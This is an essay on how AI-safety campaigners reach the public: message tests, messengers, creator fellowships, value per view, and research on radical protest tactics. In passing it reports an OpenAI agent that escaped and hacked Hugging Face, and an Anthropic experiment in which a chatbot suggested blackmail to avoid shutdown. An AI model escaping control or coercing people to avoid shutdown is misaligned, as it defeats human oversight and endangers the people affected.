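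John Sherman, who worked briefly for CAIS and now runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to approach the subject by "side roads". He wants ordinary people to raise AI in their own communities, starting from whatever already bothers their neighbours. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for online creators, says his own parents can follow the argument about catastrophe when somebody explains it plainly. He complains that people in AI safety rarely try anything without firm proof that it works. His complaint is fair when applied to outreach that few people have tried, but it doesn't help a funder choose which attempt to back.

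Some evidence suggests that everyday harms move more people to act than extinction risk does. In a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of any harm tested. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which reports the trial, also compares the 300 or so people at PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition that reportedly stopped a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but 300 was the largest turnout PauseAI had ever had.

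It is harder to establish whether these people go on to worry about extinction. The essay's main precedent is Molly Russell, a British girl whose death led her father to campaign against Instagram's algorithm. The public anger that followed helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the original harm and which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. So a law can grow far beyond the case that inspired it, but this one grew by protecting people from more kinds of online harm. A limit on training superintelligence would need a different justification, and parents who campaigned about chatbots might not see a reason to support it.

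Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing McCoy and Sherman's idea. In July and August, the firm ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they heard a script. It began with jobs, children and data centres, moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed regulations. In the first round, respondents treated catastrophe as conjecture, even though the script had started from everyday worries. The script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent that escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and respondents found catastrophe plausible.

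These focus groups had no control group, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that speakers gain some trust by raising familiar worries, and then need evidence about the larger danger. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophe. A campaign for safety testing may therefore never need to persuade the public about extinction, but a campaign for a global halt probably would, because a halt would mean giving up much more and voters would want to know why.

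Some newcomers also respond to the direct argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and the second survey came immediately afterwards. Even so, newcomers were more likely than experts to raise their estimates, which is evidence against the view that extinction is too strange an idea for beginners.

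### Do people trust speakers like themselves?

Sherman's neighbours are supposed to persuade people because they resemble their audience. Campaign consultants often say the same about advertisements that feature nurses or ordinary voters, but the evidence is weak. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran through one testing company in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Among the 2020 advertisements, those with an everyday person, a health worker or a Republican as the speaker were not consistently more persuasive. Of the 39 patterns the paper checked across elections, only one held up: pushier advertisements did more for a candidate's popularity, though not for votes.

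The campaigns were all Democratic or left-leaning, and they didn't assign speakers to scripts at random, so a good messenger could have been given a bad script. A stranger who looks like you is also very different from a friend, and PauseAI's argument is mostly about friends. PauseAI cites Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants already believed in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising than those who withdrew. Friends may therefore be very good at getting believers to take part, but no better than anyone else at persuading sceptics.

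A speaker's persuasiveness depends on more than similarity to the audience. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* studied how convincing readers found arguments from writers in their own party and in the other one. The result stated in its title would be surprising if people mainly believed others like themselves.

On AI, a few eminent speakers might still fail to reach part of the country. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults (2026) found that opinion on AI was not polarised, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. That gap, along with conservatives' indifference to Altman and Amodei, is a reason to find other messengers. But Engagious changed the evidence in its script, and the revised version worked on both sides. A disciplined campaign could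 give everyone that script.

### More attempts, more successes

Campaigners are bad at guessing which messages will work. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study of 172 messages that political professionals had used on 21 issues. Researchers first measured the messages' effects on 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict which had persuaded most. Both groups did barely better than chance, and experience didn't help the professionals. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, by contrast, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks, and academics and practitioners predicted more accurately than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

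If nobody can predict which message will work best, it seems sensible to try many. Hewitt and colleagues found that an advertisement is commonly about 50% more or less persuasive than average. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve with that spread, the best of five advertisements should be about 1.6 times as effective as the average one, and the best of sixty about 2.2 times. Testing sixty advertisements instead of five therefore brings a useful but fairly modest improvement.

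Even this improvement requires somebody to find the best message and use it. Sixty speakers who each keep their own message, and never learn how the others did, will persuade about as well as the average message does. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers in the Yale study, advises campaigns to test messages in survey experiments. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign with a media budget between $500,000 and $5 million did best when it spent roughly 10% to 13% of that budget on making and testing advertisements. A single organisation can do this by writing sixty drafts, testing them and using only the best.

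Independent speakers produce messages that an organisation's staff would never have written, or would have rejected as too odd. They also bring their own audiences, and audience size varies far more than persuasiveness, as ControlAI found with its sponsored videos. When a few attempts do far better than the rest, extra attempts are worth more than they would be if results followed a bell curve.

### Five speakers or sixty?

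Suppose, using invented numbers, that each speaker has a 5% chance of a breakthrough and a 1% chance of an incident that damages the speaker's reputation. If speakers' outcomes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* speakers has a breakthrough is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so adding speakers raises both.

| Invented case | At least one breakthrough | At least one damaging incident |
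|---|---|---|
| 5 independent speakers | 23% | 5% |
| 60 independent speakers | 95% | 45% |
| 60 speakers sharing 10 approaches | 40% | 10% |
| 60 speakers sharing 10 approaches but making their own mistakes | 40% | 45% |

The last two rows show what happens when speakers copy one another. If sixty people use only ten approaches, and each approach succeeds or fails as a whole, the movement has made only ten independent attempts. Incidents also become rarer if the approach itself causes them. But a threat or a reckless post usually comes from one person, and sharing talking points doesn't prevent it. A movement that gives everyone the same script but no training could end up in the last row, with most of the risk of sixty speakers and much less of the benefit.

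How far the damage spreads matters even more. If it stays with the speaker responsible, sixty speakers are clearly better than five, because losing one would cost the movement a sixtieth of its voices instead of a fifth. At the other extreme, if a single incident cancels every breakthrough, and breakthroughs and incidents are unrelated, the chance of a breakthrough with no incident is 22% with five speakers and 52% with sixty. It peaks at about 59% with 35 speakers and falls to 13% with 200, which is worse than with five.

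That calculation counts only new successes. If an incident could also sink a bill that was about to pass, the chance of losing it would be 45% with sixty speakers and 5% with five. A movement with little to lose should therefore want more speakers than one with a good bill in committee, unless the damage can be confined to the speaker involved.

Real groups are less independent than the sixty in the example. PauseAI wrote in 2026 that its money would last until October. If it had closed, other groups could have carried on, which is an advantage over relying on one organisation. But PauseAI shares its largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, with other campaigns, so a change in the institute's funding decisions could weaken several groups at once.

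Groups' reputations can be linked in the same way. When PauseAI's essay stressed that PauseAI US is separate, a commenter replied that only a new name, not a disclaimer, would stop people from crediting or blaming each group for what the other does. Another commenter, who objected to how the leader of PauseAI US attacks people online, said he would not donate to PauseAI either while the two groups shared a name.

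## Which messages and messengers change minds about AI?

If a whole movement repeats one message, that message has to work on nearly everyone. Campaigners and academics have tested a fair number of messages about AI since 2024, and those about jobs and children have usually done better than those about extinction. However, most of these tests measured which arguments people prefer. Only a few measured whether an argument changed anyone's mind, and hardly any tracked what people did afterwards.

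### Does one frame win everywhere?

The newest test came close to finding a message for everyone. The script that Engagious had settled on by August 2026 moved through a sequence of frames, from everyday worries to the escaped OpenAI agent to catastrophe. It worked on both conservatives and liberals, though they had different reservations. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked the measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on if the US restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

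The firm also found that the argument "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. When the firm replaced it with the complaint that AI is dehumanising, the score improved on both sides, slightly more among liberals.

Campaigners may not have much persuading left to do on policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute is an advocacy pollster, and few people would probably tell any pollster that they oppose an off switch. But even if real support is somewhat lower, a better message can't raise it very far, though it could make people care enough to act.

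The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, its study *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over, so they couldn't rate everything highly. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

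The ranking was fairly consistent across the population. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, but jobs and children did well in nearly every group. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

There are still reasons to doubt that jobs should be the movement's one message. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may be bad at producing the political action the researchers were looking for. Children may be a safer theme for a movement that can't control its speakers' wording, since all three messages about children did about equally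 well.

The winner also depends on which themes the researchers included, and they didn't include the environment, which scored highest in Social Change Lab's British trial. And a ranking puts some theme last even if people worry about all of them. When pollsters ask about each theme separately, people apparently worry to a similar degree about jobs, relationships and losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships.

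The paper gives three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives. Its search data fit the last reason much better than the first, since people were evidently willing to read about the death of a particular child. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the CAIS statement and the first AI Safety Summit, but searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

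If the main problem with warning about extinction is that it seems abstract, a real incident should help. Engagious found roughly this when it told people about the escaped agent. Most hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The October 2025 ranking may therefore underestimate how well a warning about catastrophe can work now. But the script that worked needed time to build up to that warning, which a slogan or a 15-second video doesn't allow.

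### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the movement often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. If they're right, allies who stress different risks are competing for the public's attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines with their opening text, about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

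Reading five headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These increases are small, about 6–7% of the scale's range, but reasonable for so little reading. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely than existential ones.

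One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

So a campaigner who warns about extinction probably doesn't make her audience care less about deepfakes. This removes one argument for making everybody use the same frame, at least for individual readers. Institutions may be different, because they can't deal with two issues at once as easily as a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.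 The result also doesn't answer Leicht's fear that present harms will crowd out extinction.

Estimates of how much people change their minds also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people read a three-minute explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said the same about their support for federal regulation. These effects look much larger than a quarter of a point on a scale, but people who have just read an article can easily guess what its author hopes to hear, and they may misremember what they thought three minutes earlier. Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups, so they didn't have to ask people how much they had changed.

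### Two creator programmes

Much of the movement's money for public communication now goes to people who write their own messages. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Two residential programmes that year gave creators different amounts of freedom, which makes them a rough natural experiment.

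The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh co-founded, brought 11 creators to San Francisco for eight weeks from January. They worked with mentors, and 60% of what they made had to address AI's impact on society, which left them plenty of room to choose their approach. Janet Oganah, for example, who was born in Kenya and has an audience that is about 70% women, mostly covers AI through work and jobs.

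Plz Don't Kill Us was bigger and much looser. Aella, a writer and sex worker with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Berkeley's Lighthaven conference centre, housed nearly 60 creators there throughout July. MIRI paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, each fellow had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. Videos could be about anything that wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and the organisers kept telling fellows they didn't have to mention AI.

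| | Frame Fellowship | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | 11, from more than 150 applicants | Nearly 60 |
| Length | Eight weeks | One month |
| Required content | 60% on AI's impact on society | None |
| Output | More than 260 pieces | Up to about 1,800 videos |
| Views | More than 7 million, by the organisers' estimate | No total; one video about AI passed 6 million |
| Cost | Not given with the results | $800,000 fundraising target |
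| What organisers counted as success | Reach, audience growth, later funding or work | Views per dollar, creators who choose to cover AI, a network to call on |

The cost figure for Plz Don't Kill Us comes from the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, which put the programme at roughly 60% of its target before it began. The programme's final cost may have been quite different.

Neither set of results shows that control helps or hurts. Frame chose fewer people, some with established audiences, and gave them twice as long. At Plz Don't Kill Us, most fellows never went viral, and the most-watched video on the programme's feed was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. But its organisers expected many failures and hoped for a few big successes. They also hoped creators would bring the subject to their existing audiences. Avalon Warren did this with a video about the OpenAI agent's break-in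 at Hugging Face. She had mostly posted about hair and fashion, and her 1.3 million followers would probably never have watched a ControlAI briefing.

Fernandez considered the risks of this freedom before the programme began. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, he accepts that reaching more people will mean worse arguments on average, but he won't tolerate deliberately misleading content or incitement to violence. Honest mistakes call for a correction, and he will eventually break publicly with a creator who is repeatedly careless. He admits that the hardest cases are those where he thinks a creator is misleading people about something complicated but can't prove it.

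He also raises a good objection to his own project. Sceptics tend to judge a position by the average argument they hear for it, so adding many weak arguments could hurt the cause. He gives this objection little weight because he thinks it's too clever to override the simple case for telling people that companies are gambling with their lives. Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest he should give it more, since weak arguments sometimes backfired when people read them alongside a strong opposing one.

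### Why did the videos converge on extinction?

The creators in Plz Don't Kill Us converged on the message that extinction should be taken seriously, though nobody had required it. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone to argue the opposite if that felt right to them. The reporter for Transformer watched hundreds of the programme's videos and never found one that did. At the Stop the AI Race protest in July, she saw many posters made at the programme, including one that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

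Selection probably explains a lot of this. Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly every fellow the reporter spoke to had applied because of Aella. The application form included a deliberately off-putting sexual question, partly to deter people who would dislike the group. The fellows were diverse in many ways, and included an opera singer, a Chilean law student and a techno-optimist, but people who think talk of extinction is nonsense had little reason to apply for a month-long programme called Plz Don't Kill Us.

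The fellows also lived together, rent-free, among people who took the danger seriously, and Eliezer Yudkowsky visited. Fernandez himself said that fellows who thought the organisers were cool would have "some incentive to agree" with them, and that a fellowship becomes an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless its organisers try very hard to avoid it. The daily midnight deadline probably added to this influence, because a tired creator will often use whatever idea people were discussing at dinner.

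However, some fellows may have found the argument convincing. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised its median estimate of the danger by 20 percentage points after a single event, and these creators had a month. An observer can't tell persuasion from conformity during the fellowship, but the difference should show once the fellows go home, when those who were persuaded will presumably keep making the videos for their own audiences instead of going back to hair and make-up.

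Creators who never meet one another might converge too, because audiences reward drama. At the event The Philadelphia Inquirer covered, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, described a video that had flopped. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. People will click on a video about murder even if, as the Seismic test suggests, extinction is the theme least likely to make them sign a petition. A movement that judges its creators by views could therefore end up with more extreme messages without anyone choosing them.

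Money can have a similar effect. About 60% of Frame's first fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups that included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Seismic. For its second cohort, which ran from September to November 2026, Frame placed several of its 14 creators with AI safety organisations. A creator who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend a future employer. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, is in a stronger position. ControlAI sponsored an episode of his show, but he still said publicly that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

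Because their messages converged, the nearly 60 fellows gave the movement far fewer than 60 independent attempts to change minds. The programme's 6-million-view video, by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, was an exception. It corrected misinformation about how much water data centres use. An organisation that wanted to stay friendly with data-centre protesters would probably never have commissioned it.

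Team Human, one of three initiatives that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) launched within about a week in October, may offer another way to get variety. It sets the ask but lets signatories give their own reasons, and those reasons range widely. Plz Don't Kill Us set neither the ask nor the reasons, and mostly got one reason. CAIS chooses which signatories' reasons to display, so it may be selecting for variety. Still, Team Human's best-known members already had careers and audiences, which probably does more to keep voices independent than telling newcomers they can say whatever they like.

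CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored at Plz Don't Kill Us, thinks the organisers would have to go further and start "losing control of the narrative". CJ complains that without a moral argument, such as one against billionaires or for traditional families, the programme will reach only people who already agree with its founders. But a funder who took this advice would have to pay for arguments it considers wrong, and CJ doubts that these funders "are willing to let go of being right".

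### What is a view worth?

One of the organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us hoped that it would produce more views per dollar than advertising. The best-known attempt to put numbers on this kind of comparison is by Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, who ranked AI safety channels on YouTube and elsewhere. Their measure is:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

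*Qa* is the importance of the audience, where a random person counts as 1 and an influential one counts for more. *Qf* is how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of a video by Robert Miles, a long-established explainer of AI safety. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the message matches the values of the person doing the calculation. The total is then divided by the cost, including the value of unpaid time.

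Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. YouTube advertising, at about three cents for a 15-second view, buys about 8 minutes per dollar. This comparison favors the channels, because only their minutes are weighted for quality. With these weights, a viewer of Robert Miles counts as 12 people and a viewer of Rational Animations, an animated channel, as 4.

Some videos got more viewing time per dollar than advertising, even without any weights. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made two long films about AI risk in 2025. Including staff time, they cost 11 and 39 cents per hour watched, or about 550 and 150 minutes per dollar. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, pitched its creator fellowship on a figure of about 120 minutes per dollar. But 80,000 Hours had expected its first film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views and it got 8.9 million, and averages that include such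 a success are a poor guide to how the next video will do.

The data are also shaky. A creator whose short videos had scored 18 recalculated the figure as 389, partly by correcting the minutes watched and using a lower cost. Abramovitch rejected the lower cost because it left out weeks of unpaid work. The creator also pointed out that the ranking had counted all 17 million views of the Future of Life Institute's channel as views of its podcast, which had about 1 million. Chen later co-founded Frame, so he has an interest in video appearing to be good value.

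The choice of *Qm*, the score a donor gives a video's message, matters most for the dispute over message control. A donor who wants viewers to become safety researchers might give a video calling for a pause a score of 0.5, and a video that argues against the donor's views gets a negative score. Donors who use this formula will tend to favour creators who agree with them, even if the donors think they are paying for independent voices.

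At three cents a view, advertising would have cost about $210,000 to get Frame's 7 million views. To match what advertising could buy, Plz Don't Kill Us would have needed about 16 million views if it spent 60% of its target, and nearly 27 million if it spent all of it. NessAiver's video provides a good part of the lower figure, but videos about salt made from tears would also count toward that total. Abramovitch and Chen found that ordinary YouTube videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than short ones.

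None of these figures shows that anybody changed their mind. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour of video could be worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. One proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, would pay 80 people to attend watch parties at Berkeley and check whether they showed signs of curiosity and further learning. That would be an improvement, but researchers would learn more by showing the videos to a random half of a much larger sample and then questioning everybody, as Hewitt and colleagues did with campaign advertisements.

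There is a little evidence on which messages get people to act. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video entirely about emailing a representative with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations got about 18 times as many views and, by one creator's account, far fewer emails. The Siliconversations video used the extinction frame, which does badly in message tests, but its viewers had chosen a channel about AI, and the channel asked them to do one very easy thing. Emails are also easy for politicians to ignore. At the rate lgonza estimated for British constituents, 2,000 emails would win ControlAI one or two signatures.

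## Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

A movement with many independent voices will almost certainly include some that its moderate members dislike. How much this matters depends on how the other groups' reputations change when one group goes too far. Sociologists call any resulting rise or fall in support for the moderates or for the cause a radical flank effect.

Suppose a voter sees on the news that protesters have blocked the doors of an AI company, and the next day she hears a policy researcher ask for mandatory safety tests. She may think he sounds sensible compared with the protesters, so the contrast helps him. Or she may decide that people who worry about AI are fanatics, including him, so the association hurts him. The difference is whether she sees the researcher and the protesters as separate groups or as one. The same protest can therefore help him with one voter and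 hurt him with another, or have both effects on the same voter.

Researchers also measure different outcomes, which is one reason their results seem to conflict. A radical group might change support for a moderate group, support for the cause, or what governments do. After a road blockade, more people might back a climate charity while public support for climate laws falls, and government policy might not follow either change.

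### Experiments on support for moderates

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, and kept the description of the second, moderate group the same.

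In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged energy companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

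Average support for the moderate group came out as follows.

| What the other group was like | Animal rights (1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments. In the climate experiment, support rose overall from 69.3 to 73.2. If 100 people were lined up by how much they support the moderate group, an increase of this size would move the person in the middle past five or six others. Participants' willingness to sign the group's petition or attend its events rose by a similar amount. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

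Radical demands, by contrast, didn't reliably raise support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because most of the movement's radicals make radical demands but stay within the law. Some of them hope that calling for a ban will make milder regulation look reasonable, as campaigners argued after the veto of SB 1047. These experiments provide little evidence that this works. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands reduced support for the radical group about twice as much as radical tactics did, and support for the moderates barely rose. However, participants were rating organisations, and a legislator comparing a ban with a reporting requirement might react differently.

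Stop AI combines radical demands with illegal tactics. In both experiments, the moderates gained less from a group with radical demands and radical tactics than from one with radical tactics alone, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast. People saw the moderates as less radical, so they identified with them more and supported them more. The climate experiment also gave some evidence of association. Part of the moderates' gain came through participants' belief that other people supported the moderates, and once the researchers controlled for that belief, radical tactics had a negative effect on support. Contrast outweighed association overall, but the design favoured contrast because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who reads about a blockade in May and a lobbying group in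 September may remember only that both were activists.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *The Radical Flank* (2024). Participants read a fake newspaper article about two groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. In the British experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group averaged 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the other group was violent. In the line of 100 people, this increase would move the person in the middle past about 19 others, a much larger gain than in the climate experiment.

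Dasch and colleagues found a weaker effect when they tested 455 Americans. Their article described a campaign against fracking in which the violent group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Support for the peaceful group was 3.56 when it appeared beside another peaceful group and 3.83 when it appeared beside the violent one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Appearing beside the violent group raised support by about half a point among people who cared a lot about the environment, but not among those who cared little. The difference between these two sets of people wasn't statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that moderates gain mainly among sympathisers.

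The violent group came off worse. It scored 2.70 when both groups were violent, but 1.91 next to a peaceful one.

In the American experiment's article, the two groups had once been a single organisation and had split over tactics, much as Stop AI's founders left PauseAI because it wouldn't allow illegal action. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this shared history may have weakened the contrast. Another possible explanation is that the British participants were unusually concerned about the environment. Only 6.8% of them scored at or below the middle of the scale for environmental concern.

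Moderates sometimes gain from a radical flank, but they shouldn't expect to, since the largest experiment found no benefit. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) showed 8,001 French adults either no protest or one of four: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests didn't raise support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided people evenly between the five conditions, they had a better than nine in ten chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, so the result is hard to attribute to chance.

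### Does the cause lose support?

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in 2020 on how extreme protest affects a movement as a whole. Participants supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and this held for movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. In five of the six experiments, participants also supported the movement's central cause less, largely regardless of their own politics. They saw the tactics as immoral, so they felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

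Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments, which had the more hopeful result. Both sets of findings can be true, since a voter may like a moderate group more because it doesn't throw stones, but like the movement as a whole less because some of its members do.

In France, Fuller and colleagues also found that extreme protests reduced people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Support fell further as the protests became more extreme.

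Other researchers found that radical protests made people dislike the protesters but didn't reduce support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the UK. Blockades and spray paint lowered participants' opinion of the activists, but not their support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. A survey experiment by Philippe Joly and colleagues found that people disliked obstructive protests, but their support for the activists' goals didn't change significantly. Simpson and colleagues also measured support for the wider cause, for example by asking whether people intended to eat less meat, and found no drop.

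Extreme protest nearly always hurts the group that carries it out, but only sometimes hurts its cause. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. An experiment with an invented group measures people's first reaction, which is often annoyance, while people who live through a real campaign see many protests and may get used to them. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* describes surveys of the public taken just before, just after and six months after the British group Animal Rising protested at the Grand National horse race in 2023. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive protest can worsen attitudes towards animals at first, but that the backlash doesn't last.

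James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, makes a different objection to the experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. He points out that they show the moderate and the radical protest to equally large audiences, while outside a laboratory far more people see the radical one. He argues that even if the radical protest does less good per viewer, it may do more good in total.

This works only if the average viewer comes away at least slightly more favourable. In the French experiment, viewers of extreme protests were less supportive than people who saw no protest, and in that case a bigger audience means a bigger loss of support. His argument is stronger for causes that people already agree with but rarely think about, because attention could make politicians act even if it persuades nobody.

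### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Just Stop Oil staged disruptive protests in Britain for three years. Its activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting, interrupted sporting events and, for a week in November 2022, climbed the gantries over the M25 motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after the motorway protests to see whether the protests changed their views of Friends of the Earth, an established environmental organisation with much milder tactics. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2024.

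Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase equivalent to about 1.75 million people. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, as expected from a contrast effect.

However, the protests probably don't account for all of those people. On the survey's scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Taken at face value, these figures mean that increased awareness explains about 0.02 of the 0.06-point average rise in support, or roughly a third. The rest may have come from news about COP27, the United Nations climate summit held in the same fortnight. Answering the same questions twice could also have had an effect, since the survey put the two organisations side by side.

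The protests did not measurably increase support for climate policies. Support did rise, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, and if anything slightly less. Social Change Lab attributed the rise to the summit. There were weak signs of polarisation, as support fell among people who already disliked moderate climate groups and rose among those who liked them. Three earlier polls of about 2,000 people each, which Social Change Lab commissioned around the protests of spring 2022, also found no loss of support for climate policies.

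*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) looked at policy as well as opinion. Just Stop Oil's main demand was an end to new oil and gas licences. The group got far more newspaper coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, and coverage of licences then rose from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a summer of protests. Insulate Britain, an earlier group that also used civil disobedience, had drawn attention to home insulation in the same way.

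Most people noticed Just Stop Oil's protests without learning what they were for. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. In a separate survey, 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group.

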